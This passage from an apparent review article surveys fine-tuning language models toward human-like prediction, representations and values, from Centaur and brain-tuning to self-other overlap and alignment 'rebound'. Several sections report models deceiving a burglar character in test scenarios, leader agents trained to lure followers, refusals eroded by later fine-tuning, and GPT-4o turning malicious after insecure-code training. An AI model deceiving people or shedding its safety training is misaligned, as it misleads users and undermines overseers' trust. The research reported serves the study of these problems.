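| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |

The Llama and Qwen models showed the same order on every task. The transfer to shopping is the most useful result, because the products were real, with written descriptions, and it would be hard to list all the preferences a shopper might have. But all three tasks involve inferring someone's taste from repeated choices.

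Wrong answers alone didn't produce the benefit. Gemma reached only 45% on flights when the team replaced 40% of the correct answers with random errors. The program's method of updating mattered more than its starting prior, since the tuned model still reached 66% when that prior was deliberately opposed to Gemma's own.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of the tuned Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on the program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. A linear readout of the first model's middle layers also recovered the program's beliefs about the user more accurately than a readout of the second model did. When the researchers transferred these internal beliefs into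 the second model, its recommendations moved part of the way toward the program's. The tuning therefore seems to have changed how the model represents a user as well as which flight it recommends.

### An ideal that people don't follow

Bayesian teaching gives a model a normative prior, a standard for how one ought to reason. People fell well short of this standard when 720 of them took the assistant's role. Their accuracy rose from 39% after one round to 47% after five, while the Bayesian program's rose from 58% to 81%. With little evidence, people tended to use shortcuts such as always recommending the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues say they did not set out to reproduce human behaviour, and that most assistants should reason well instead of copying people's errors.

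The program's starting assumptions aren't human either, since it assigns the same probability to a user who wants long, expensive flights as to one who wants short, cheap ones. When 500 people took the user's role, the untuned models did well from the start, probably because they already tended to predict that people want cheap flights. But they didn't improve as they were given more choices.

Real users also violate the program's assumption that people always pick what suits them best. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. In the example, if a user who cares only about price carelessly picks flight B, the program assigns the true explanation a probability of zero, and no later choice can raise it. The fine-tuned models were less rigid and predicted real people's choices better than the program they had learned from.

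### Centaur

Centaur is a language model fine-tuned to predict what participants in psychology experiments will do, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments that they rewrote as text, with 10,681,650 choices from 60,092 participants. Each text contains the instructions and one participant's whole session, and training counts only the model's errors in predicting that participant's responses.

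The tuning method, QLoRA, stores the original weights W at low precision and leaves them unchanged. For each layer, it learns two narrow matrices, L₁ and L₂, whose product adjusts the layer's output:

```
Y = XW + α · X L₁ L₂
```

X is the layer's input and α sets the size of the adjustment. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. The team used a width of 8, so L₁ and L₂ together contain 131,072 numbers. Across the whole model, the added weights came to 0.15% of the original number, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

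As in pretraining, the measure is the average of −log p, here for people's choices, and lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Different number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, while a score of 0.58 means 56%. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models, one of which is based on prospect theory, in all but one experiment.

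The other tests go beyond the training data to different degrees. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a task that Psych-101 already contained. The next test offered three options, while Psych-101 had similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a new domain, where fine-tuning improved predictions, but Centaur still typically assigned a probability of only 19% to the person's answer. Centaur also predicted behaviour better than untuned Llama in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

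Predicting each next choice is easier than simulating a whole session, because the prompt includes what the real person has done so far. The team therefore also had Centaur simulate whole sessions, with its own earlier choices in the prompt. In a gambling task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In economic games, it correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time but an artificial player's moves only 35% of the time. People also find the artificial player hard to predict.

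Centaur can also help researchers find a rule that people seem to follow. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues then combined the two considerations in a weighted average, which predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

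### What Centaur's predictions rely on

The main criticism of Centaur is that it may predict people's choices without taking much account of the task they are doing. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur still beat the specialised models when they removed the task from the prompt. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the person's earlier choices.

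Past choices can be very informative. If people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a model that uses only this pattern scores 0.50 (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for assigning even odds to two options. That would beat the specialised models' average of 0.56, though the comparison is rough because some experiments are harder to predict than others.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two when it was given only the sequence of choices. When the instructions were replaced with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted people's actual choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions.

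That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Centaur's predictions got significantly worse in every altered condition, so it does use the missing information. The false instruction is also an odd test of a model trained to predict people, because the prompt still showed a participant ignoring it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) adds that each critique covered only four experiments and that neither separated what the text says from its recurring format. It sets out a test of this distinction on 32 experiments.

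Others question how much the fine-tuning added. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Llama Maverick, a newer model without this fine-tuning, scored within 0.03 of Centaur, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper calls Centaur an excellent emulator of behaviour but points out that systems with different internal mechanisms can produce the same choices. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks basic human limitations and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions.

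Binz and colleagues anticipated some of this. Their gambling simulation shows that Centaur can behave plausibly without a real person's choices to copy, and they leave the task of turning the model into a theory of cognition to future work. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) notes that the published version of their paper is more cautious than an earlier one, which had called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. He still thinks it leads toward a model of behaviour without cognition.

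How much the criticism matters depends on how the model is used. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using models such as Centaur to simulate participants before running an experiment on people. The purpose is to predict how a new task would change behaviour, and a model that relies mainly on past choices would be least trustworthy for such predictions.

### Rewarding a model for sounding human

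Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained models to seem more human in conversation. They started with transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge talks to a person and a language model and guesses which is the person. GPT-5 read 557 pairs of conversations, made its own guesses and gave reasons, which the team condensed into 32 traits. GPT-5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait. A logistic regression found the weights that best separated people from models, and the team kept the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative:

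```
human-likeness = Σ (weight × rating) + constant
```

Brief, casual replies had the largest weight, 1.37, so raising their rating from 2 to 5 multiplies the estimated odds that the speaker is human by about 62. Small typos had a weight of 0.71. Asking natural follow-up questions had a weight of −0.43, so the same increase in its rating divides the odds by 3.6. Hasan and colleagues included that trait because GPT-5 had named it as a sign of a human speaker, but it lowered the odds once the other traits were taken into account.

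The score was correct about 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the original human judges. The team had eight models write doctor-patient conversations, scored the conversations, and used DPO to train seven models on 7,175 pairs. People supplied the original Turing-test conversations but didn't label any of these pairs.

In the final test, 69 people played doctors and compared two chatbots that played the same patient. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 61.8% of its comparisons with this training and 53.6% without it, with just over 200 comparisons for each version. Brevity changed most during training, and 22 of the 55 people who explained their judgments mentioned it, so shorter replies may account for much of the improvement. The larger models' scores on two tests of emotional intelligence stayed about the same. The team didn't test safety more broadly and warns that the method could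 help someone build a model for impersonation or manipulation.

### Predicting people, sounding like them and helping them

Suppose someone wants to borrow $10,000 and pay as little as possible overall. One loan costs $200 a month for five years and the other $300 a month for three. The borrower is drawn to the first because of its lower payments. A model that predicts people well would predict that the borrower will take it. A model that sounds human might recommend either one in a short message with a typo. A model that behaves as the borrower wants would point out that the first loan costs $1,200 more in total.

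The four training methods come with different measures of success:

| Study | What the main tests measured |
|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether agents and people found the same boards easier |
| Qiu and colleagues | Whether the model recommended what the user chose |
| Binz and colleagues | How well the model predicted participants' choices |
| Hasan and colleagues | Which chatbot seemed more human |

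Bayesian teaching comes closest to measuring whether a model helps the user, because recommendations are meant to serve the user. The simulated users are designed to choose the flight they prefer. But among the 500 real users, 40% of choices conflicted with preferences they had stated minutes earlier. A model trained like Centaur would learn to predict those choices too, whether they were mistakes or signs that the stated preferences were incomplete.

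## Training models to represent things as people do

Centaur learned to predict people's choices, but a model can do that without representing the world as people do. Other researchers directly train a network's representations, which are the lists of activations it produces for each image or text. They expect a model whose representations resemble people's to generalise as people do.

A network tends to treat things alike if it represents them alike. Suppose a vision model is trained on one photograph of a lizard labelled "animal". If it represents lizards much as it represents dogs, it will probably call a dog an animal too. If it represents lizards more like ferns, perhaps because both are green and appear among leaves, it may call a fern an animal instead. The photograph fits both generalisations, so the similarities between the model's representations act as an inductive bias.

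### Finding the odd one out

Psychologists measure how similar things seem to people by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the fern from a lizard, a dog and a fern presumably sees the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies the same test to neural networks. The network's odd one out is the image left over when the two with the most similar representations are paired. A network's odd-one-out accuracy is how often its choice matches people's, and guessing would give 33%.

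Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such judgments to fine-tune vision models. The judgments covered photographs of only 1,854 objects, so the team first built a teacher that could imitate people's judgments on other images. They took a large pretrained image model and learned a transformation of its representations:

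```
x′ = W x + b
```

Here x is the original representation of an image, and W and b are learned numbers. Training adjusted W and b so that the similarities between transformed representations reproduced people's judgments. It also matched the teacher's uncertainty on each triplet to estimates of people's uncertainty. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, which preserved the fine distinctions that the original model could already make. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, where the maximum possible is 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

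The teacher then judged triplets from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The team grouped these images into clusters and drew two from one cluster and one from another each time. For every triplet, the teacher gave each of the three pairs a probability of being the closest, and a student model learned to match these probabilities:

```
loss = KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)
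       + λ · (distance from the student's original weights)²
```

Suppose the student's similarities are 2 for the lizard and the fern, 1 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern. Raising e to each number and dividing by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student picks the dog as the odd one out. If the teacher gives the lizard and the dog 0.79 and splits the rest evenly between the other two pairs, the KL term is 0.75. The student can lower it by moving the lizard closer to the dog and away from the fern. Muttenthaler and colleagues found this kind of change in a real model, which before this training had represented lizards much like some plants and fruits.

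To test the students, the team collected new judgments from 473 people. On triplets drawn from broadly different categories, the models' choices matched the majority's 36% to 57% of the time before tuning and 66% to 69% afterwards. A typical participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The tuned models' uncertainty also tended to be higher on triplets that took people longer to judge, with a correlation of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.18 before tuning.

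The tuned models also did better on ordinary image tasks. When they had only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and one model's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy also improved on four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups of the same category. On photographs that models tend to misclassify but people do not, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

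This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it comes from vision models. The students also learned from a strong image model, so ordinary imitation of that model may explain part of the improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness, because predicting the next word mainly teaches them to distinguish between likely words, but they did not test this. They also caution that human judgments contain errors and contradictions that may be better left out of a technical system.

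### Learning values from similar actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the hypothesis on text. They imagine a robot whose user penalizes it for stealing candy. If the robot represents stealing a bicycle as similar, it can expect a penalty for that too. If it instead groups actions by the objects involved, it may avoid buying candy but still steal a bicycle.

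In their theory, an agent predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar actions. With two scored actions that are equally similar to the new one, and with similarities scaled so that each action's similarity to itself is 1, the prediction is

```
prediction = c_new · (y₀ + y₁) / (1 + c_old)
```

The scores are y₀ and y₁, c_new is the similarity between the new action and each old one, and c_old is the similarity between the two old ones. If both scores are −1, c_new is 0.6 and c_old is 0.5, the prediction is −0.8. An agent that wrongly sets c_new to 0.3 predicts −0.4, while an agent that wrongly sets c_old to 0.2 predicts −1.0. In this example, understating c_new by 0.3 therefore produces twice as large an error in the prediction as understating c_old by the same amount.

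People rated the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and judged how similar the actions were. The team obtained similarities for the same actions from 16 text-embedding models and several GPT models. They gave each set of similarities to a simple learning agent, which could not change them. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose one of 25 actions and received a score close to people's average rating. It then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

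Agents that judged the similarity of actions more as people do earned higher scores in both phases and chose fewer actions that people had rated as bad. As the theory predicted, similarities between familiar and new actions mattered most. The pattern also held for other values, including honesty and fairness, but for the difficulty of an action, human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. In a control experiment that scored each action by the length of its description, people's similarities no longer worked best. In simulations, agents with badly distorted similarities did worse than an agent that ignored similarity.

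Wynn and colleagues compared existing models without training any to be more human-like. The models whose similarities resembled people's may simply have been better language models, which would also help them group actions sensibly. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging them removed any disagreement about what is right.

### Scoring a model against the brain

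Similarity judgments record only the outcome of a person's thinking. Brain recordings might also contain information about how the person reached it, and the NeuroAI roadmap proposed fine-tuning models on them. Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. A scanner typically records an image about every two seconds, divided into many thousands of small cubes called voxels.

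A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict these recordings. Researchers give the model the same text or audio a person read or heard in the scanner, and fit a regression from the model's activations to each voxel's response. They then use the regression to predict responses to new material, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. Because scans are noisy, many teams divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score any model could reach. A correlation of 0.15 with a ceiling of 0.30 gives a normalised score of 0.5.

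To fine-tune a model on brain scans, researchers usually attach an extra layer, or head, that predicts the brain response from the model's activations. Training then updates the weights of both the model and the head to reduce the prediction error, so the activations should come to contain more of the information in the scans.

### Moral judgments in the scanner

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried this with moral judgments. They used brain scans from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which people read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action on a four-point scale. Raw scans can contain over 200,000 voxels, so the team used a processed version that summarises the brain as 1,024 overlapping regions.

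They fine-tuned four text models with 108 to 864 million parameters: two sizes of BERT, a larger relative called RoBERTa, and the still larger DeBERTa. Each model summarizes a passage in its representation of a marker at the start. They added one head that used this representation to predict the 1,024 regions, and another that used it to answer questions from the commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. They trained models on ETHICS, on the scans, or on both, either together or in sequence.

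Each scenario lasts for several scans, and it isn't obvious which best reflects the judgment. The team tried the average of all the scans, the middle one, one near the end, and four that matched the ends of the scenario's sentences. The scan near the end tended to give the best accuracy. The 450 fine-tuning runs took 292 hours in total.

The scans brought no reliable improvement. The table shows average accuracy on ETHICS, which has an ordinary test set and a harder one, with the number of runs in brackets:

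| Model | Test set, ETHICS only | Test set, ETHICS and scans | Hard set, ETHICS only | Hard set, ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% (7) | 57.0% (35) | 52.3% | 47.3% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% (16) | 62.0% (28) | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% (18) | 80.6% (4) | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% (3) | 52.9% (9) | 59.5% | 51.8% |

Two models did slightly better with the scans and two did worse, but these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. For BERT-large with scans, for example, the reported interval on the test set is 48.5% to 78.7%. Many runs seem to have learned almost nothing, since their accuracy was close to guessing, and the number of runs differed widely between conditions. There could therefore be a small benefit or harm that these averages don't show.

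The brain scores hardly changed either. After training on both ETHICS and the scans, they went from 0.217 to 0.213 for BERT-large, from 0.173 to 0.156 for RoBERTa and from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The models scored no better in the regions linked to morality than in the brain's visual areas, which the team had included as a control, expecting no improvement there. Because the training never produced a more brain-like model, the experiment did not test whether such a model would judge moral questions better.

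### Stories, languages and logic problems

Training on scans has worked better for speech. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025) used brain scans of eight people, taken as each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person, mostly in language areas. For each person, they tuned separate copies of three models with about 90 million parameters each: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes audio.

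Brain-tuning raised the normalised brain score in language areas by about 30% for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but did not raise it significantly for Whisper. For all three models, the match with language areas depended less on simple features of the sound, such as its frequencies. The tuned models also did better at tasks such as recognising words and classifying sentences, but not consistently at recognising emotions. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the audio removed these benefits, which is good evidence that the content of the scans mattered.

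In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned text models on brain scans of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese. The tuned models were better than the originals at predicting brain activity and at most language tasks. The benefits extended to languages the participants did not speak fluently.

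A third team, Merlin and Toneva (2026), tested the link in the opposite direction. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, they made BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama worse at predicting brain scans while preserving their ability to predict words. The prediction head learned to predict the scans, but its training signal reached the rest of the model with the sign reversed, which pushed the model to discard the information the head relied on. Comparison models were trained the same way on shuffled scans. On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost brain-related information did worse overall than the comparison models, although the effect was inconsistent for GPT-2.

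Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain scans better, and these models beat the comparison models in every setting. Results against the original pretrained models were mixed, and the originals still did better in some settings. The comparison models had undergone reversed training on shuffled scans, which may have damaged them, so comparison with the originals is a fairer test of whether brain data is useful.

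Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used scans of ten people solving 70 logic problems. The problems contained invented words: if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, is Ken pink? For each person and each layer of a model, the team fitted a regression that predicted the brain response v as W r + b, where r is the model's activations. They then calculated

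```
g = gradient, with respect to r, of similarity(W r, v)
```

Moving the activations in the direction g makes the predicted response more like the measured one. The team did this for questions that the model had got wrong and the person had got right, and stopped as soon as the model's answer became correct. When the team pooled the results from all ten people, this had corrected every mistake that six models had made. The answers were only true or false, so any change that flipped a wrong answer made it right, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. A more informative result is that real scans corrected significantly more answers than random data did when the team limited both to equally small changes. The average of the successful directions also helped four of the six models on new problems.

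The team then fine-tuned ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the correct answers, with or without an added term that made activations more similar to the scans. The term raised accuracy on new problems by 2.2% on average, and by 0.5% to 6.4% for individual models. The abstract's figure of "up to 13%" comes from comparing the best of five runs under each condition, for one model on one type of problem, so it depends heavily on luck. The average gain is still interesting because some of the models were already more accurate than the people in the scanner, who got 86.4% of the problems right.

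### Why the moral experiment may have failed

Data quality is one likely reason. Moussa and colleagues had hours of continuous listening from each person and discarded the noisy voxels, while Karpov and colleagues trained on short scenarios and used all 1,024 regions, including visual ones. Much of the activity in those scans probably came from reading the scenarios and only a little from judging them. But Xiao and colleagues succeeded with only 70 problems. They used regions linked to reasoning and combined the scans with correct answers, and both choices may have made a weak signal easier to use.

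The models also differed in what they had left to learn. Speech models rely heavily on the sound of words, so they can learn something about meaning from brain scans of people following a story. When Moussa and colleagues trained speech models on the representations of text models instead of brain scans, performance improved on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. Text may therefore be a cheaper source of some of the same information. Models such as BERT, however, have already learned from text, and the ETHICS labels trained them directly on the judgments that the benchmark tests.

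Brain scores are hard to interpret. A model can improve at language tasks without a significantly higher score, as Whisper did. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that their match with the brain's language areas tracked knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than world knowledge and reasoning. A score can also be high simply because brains and models both respond differently to different types of problem. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, models reached about 76% of the ceiling in reasoning regions across all problems, but only about 27% within either of the two types, so the difference between types probably accounts for much of the higher figure.

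The successful experiments show that scans can improve a model's grasp of language and logic, usually by a modest amount. None of them tested values, so they don't show whether scans can make a model more honest or considerate.

### Self-other overlap

Neuroscience can also suggest a training goal without supplying brain recordings. Some researchers link empathy to an overlap in how the brain represents oneself and other people. People who have made extreme sacrifices for others show more of this overlap when they see someone in distress, while people with psychopathic traits show less in response to pain. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, proposed training a similar overlap into language models to make them less deceptive.

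They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one pair, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself, or Bob intends to steal the item and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. The loss is the average squared difference between the model's activations for the two prompts:

```
loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²
```

A_self and A_other are the outputs of the attention component in one chosen layer. If an activation is 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second, it contributes 0.36 to the average, and this falls to 0.04 once the values are 0.7 and 0.5. The loss has no term for honesty, and the training data contains no examples of honest answers.

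In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains something cheap and another something expensive, which the model is told to steal before anyone else does. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and an answer counts as deceptive if it sends him to the cheap one. The team trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 variations with new objects and rooms. They also tried two less similar scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers:

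| Test | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, before training | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape room, before training | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100 |
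| Escape room, after training | 59.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The reductions are large, although the figures depend on how the test is set up. An earlier abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gave Mistral's rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after. Training had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, Mistral stayed at about 7.3, while Gemma fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and CalmeRys from 9.0 to 8.5.

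Too much overlap could leave a model unable to tell its own point of view from someone else's. To check for this, the team described a situation where the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma always answered correctly after training, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time.

The training may have taught a narrower response than honesty. Someone choosing a room for themselves would pick the one with the valuable object, so making the two prompts more alike could teach the model to name that room to anyone who asks. This would count as honest in the burglar test, because Bob always wants to know where the valuable object is. Mistral's results support this suspicion, since its answers changed in the burglar scenario but almost never in the treasure hunt. The two larger models did much better in the treasure hunt, which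 suggests they learned something broader. But the treasure hunt and the escape room also concern the location of something that both the model and Bob want.

A variation would help to distinguish the two explanations. Bob could ask where the cheap object is, in a situation where the model gains by misleading him. An honest model would name the correct room, while one that had only learned the habit would still send him to the room with the expensive object.

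Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on small networks that control agents in a game. One agent, the leader, knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and the other follows it. The team first rewarded the leader for luring the follower to the wrong landmark, then continued training with the overlap loss and a term that kept the leader's movements close to its earlier ones. Although the reward for luring stayed in place, the leader came to behave much like an agent that never had a reason to deceive. The average overlap also separated deceptive agents from honest ones perfectly, given at least 500 episodes for each. But the test involved only two kinds of agent, neither of which had been trained to hide its intentions.

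## Whether the added bias lasts

A human bias added during fine-tuning competes with the bias the model already has from pretraining. Pretraining makes some properties of text easy for a network to detect, and fine-tuning may build on those even when people intended the model to rely on others. Pretraining also uses far more data than fine-tuning, so a tuned model may drift back toward its earlier behaviour.

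### Features that are easy to detect

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt had a certain target feature, and for a negative one if it didn't. A second, spurious feature usually appeared alongside the target, so the model could also earn reward by following that one. In one task, the target was the word "film" and the spurious feature was the article "A":

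| Prompt begins | Has "film" | Has "A" | Rewarded continuation | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film review: | Yes | Yes | Positive | (1 − p)/2 |
| Movie review: | No | No | Negative | (1 − p)/2 |
| A movie review: | No | Yes | Negative | p |
| Film review: | Yes | No | Positive | None |

When p is zero, following "film" and following "A" earn the same reward on every training prompt. The team calls p the evidence against the spurious feature, "A". With p at 0.05, about 1,230 of the 24,576 training prompts show that "A" is the wrong feature to follow.

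Extractability is how easily a model can detect a feature before fine-tuning. To measure it, the team trained a classifier to detect the feature and counted the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with its help, a total called the minimum description length. If the classifier gives the correct label probability q, transmitting that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at q = 0.9. A classifier that learns quickly therefore needs few bits. Detecting "A" took 113 bits and detecting "film" took 174. Dividing the first number by the second gives a relative extractability of 0.65. A value above 1 would mean that the target was the easier feature to detect.

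Six pairs of features had ratios from 0.19 to 5.64. When p was zero, models with relatively easy targets earned more reward on prompts where the two features disagreed. Cruz and colleagues report statistically significant correlations, though each set of tasks contained only four to six pairs. Models also needed more evidence when the target was harder. To earn high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, the model needed p = 0.01 in the "film" task, 0.05 in a task with a ratio of 0.57, and 0.5 in the hardest task, where the target was an even number of spaces near the start of the prompt.

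Results were mixed on prompts with only the target feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. A model can learn that "A movie review" calls for a negative continuation without learning that "film" alone calls for a positive one. In the hardest task, strong evidence against the spurious feature led the model to write negative continuations for every prompt. The team discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results cover only runs that had partly succeeded.

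If the same pattern holds for human feedback, the number of comparisons a model needs to learn "be correct" rather than "be long" depends on the model as well as on the people giving the feedback. Length is presumably much easier to detect than correctness, so a few careful comparisons may not be enough. Later work studies whole behaviours rather than single words, and uses a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict where the effects of narrow training will spread.

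### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a way to compress text, since better predictions make the stored text shorter. The compression rate is the encoded length divided by the original length, and lowering it is equivalent to lowering the training loss.

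They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, with a probability at every branch. A model trained on several datasets learns an average of their trees, weighted by size. Suppose D₁ is the large pretraining set and D₂ the small alignment set, and a still smaller third set then disturbs the model. Under their assumptions, compression of both sets gets worse, and

```
change for D₂  ≈  k × change for D₁,     where k = |D₁| / |D₂|
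```

up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment used 1 billion, k is 10,000. Taking the constant as 1, further tuning that costs 0.00002 extra bits per token on the pretraining text costs 0.2 extra bits per token on the alignment text. Over a 50-token refusal this adds up to 10 bits, which makes the refusal about 1,000 times less probable. The model's predictions of ordinary text would hardly change.

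Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. Under the same force, each spring stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, which represents the size of the dataset. In the example, the pretraining spring is 10,000 times stiffer than the alignment spring.

The first of two tests of this idea used three successive versions of a model, saved during fine-tuning, and answers collected from each. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.167 against 0.235, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model was easier to change.

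Their other test measured what they call rebound. They trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with higher scores but fell faster, and the decline later slowed. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions contribute most to rebound.

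### Where the spring analogy fails

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on the alignment data after pretraining. If the combined data had 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the alignment text would barely affect the average. Yet InstructGPT differed noticeably from GPT-3 after further training on far less data than GPT-3 had seen. The proof also assumes that probability is distributed across the tree in a particular way, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation.

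Unlike a stretched spring, which returns when released, a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again. In the rebound experiments, the later training data were themselves negative or unsafe, so part of the fall was ordinary learning from those data. There is also evidence that models, unlike springs, retain a trace of how long they were fine-tuned.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. They split the change in a model's alignment during supervised fine-tuning into the pull of the new data and a "rebound force" that depends on the model's current probabilities. If training on one token affects only that token, the rebound force is

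```
rebound = −S · Σ a² + (1 − S) · Σ b²
```

Here S is the probability that the response is aligned, a stands for the probabilities of the next tokens in aligned responses, and b for those in other responses. Suppose S is 0.9 and the other responses are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every aligned response starts with the same token, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If aligned responses are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is only −0.08. A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore lose its refusals more easily than one that varies its wording.

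The experiments supported this prediction. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost safe behaviour faster after learning it from a fixed template than from varied answers, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Misaligned models also returned to normal quickly when trained on harmless data, so the instability isn't specific to good behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then looked for traces of earlier training. They trained models toward a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training, and chose checkpoints that scored about the same as the original model. When they repeated the first training, models that had originally trained for longer relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safety, sentiment and misalignment. Models that behave alike can thus differ in how quickly they learn something next, which the analogy of a simple spring can't explain. The team describes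 the results only as consistent with its theory, because it could not measure the forces directly in models of this size.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The training examples are consistent with a model that behaves badly everywhere, as well as with the model most people would expect, which writes worse code and otherwise behaves as before.

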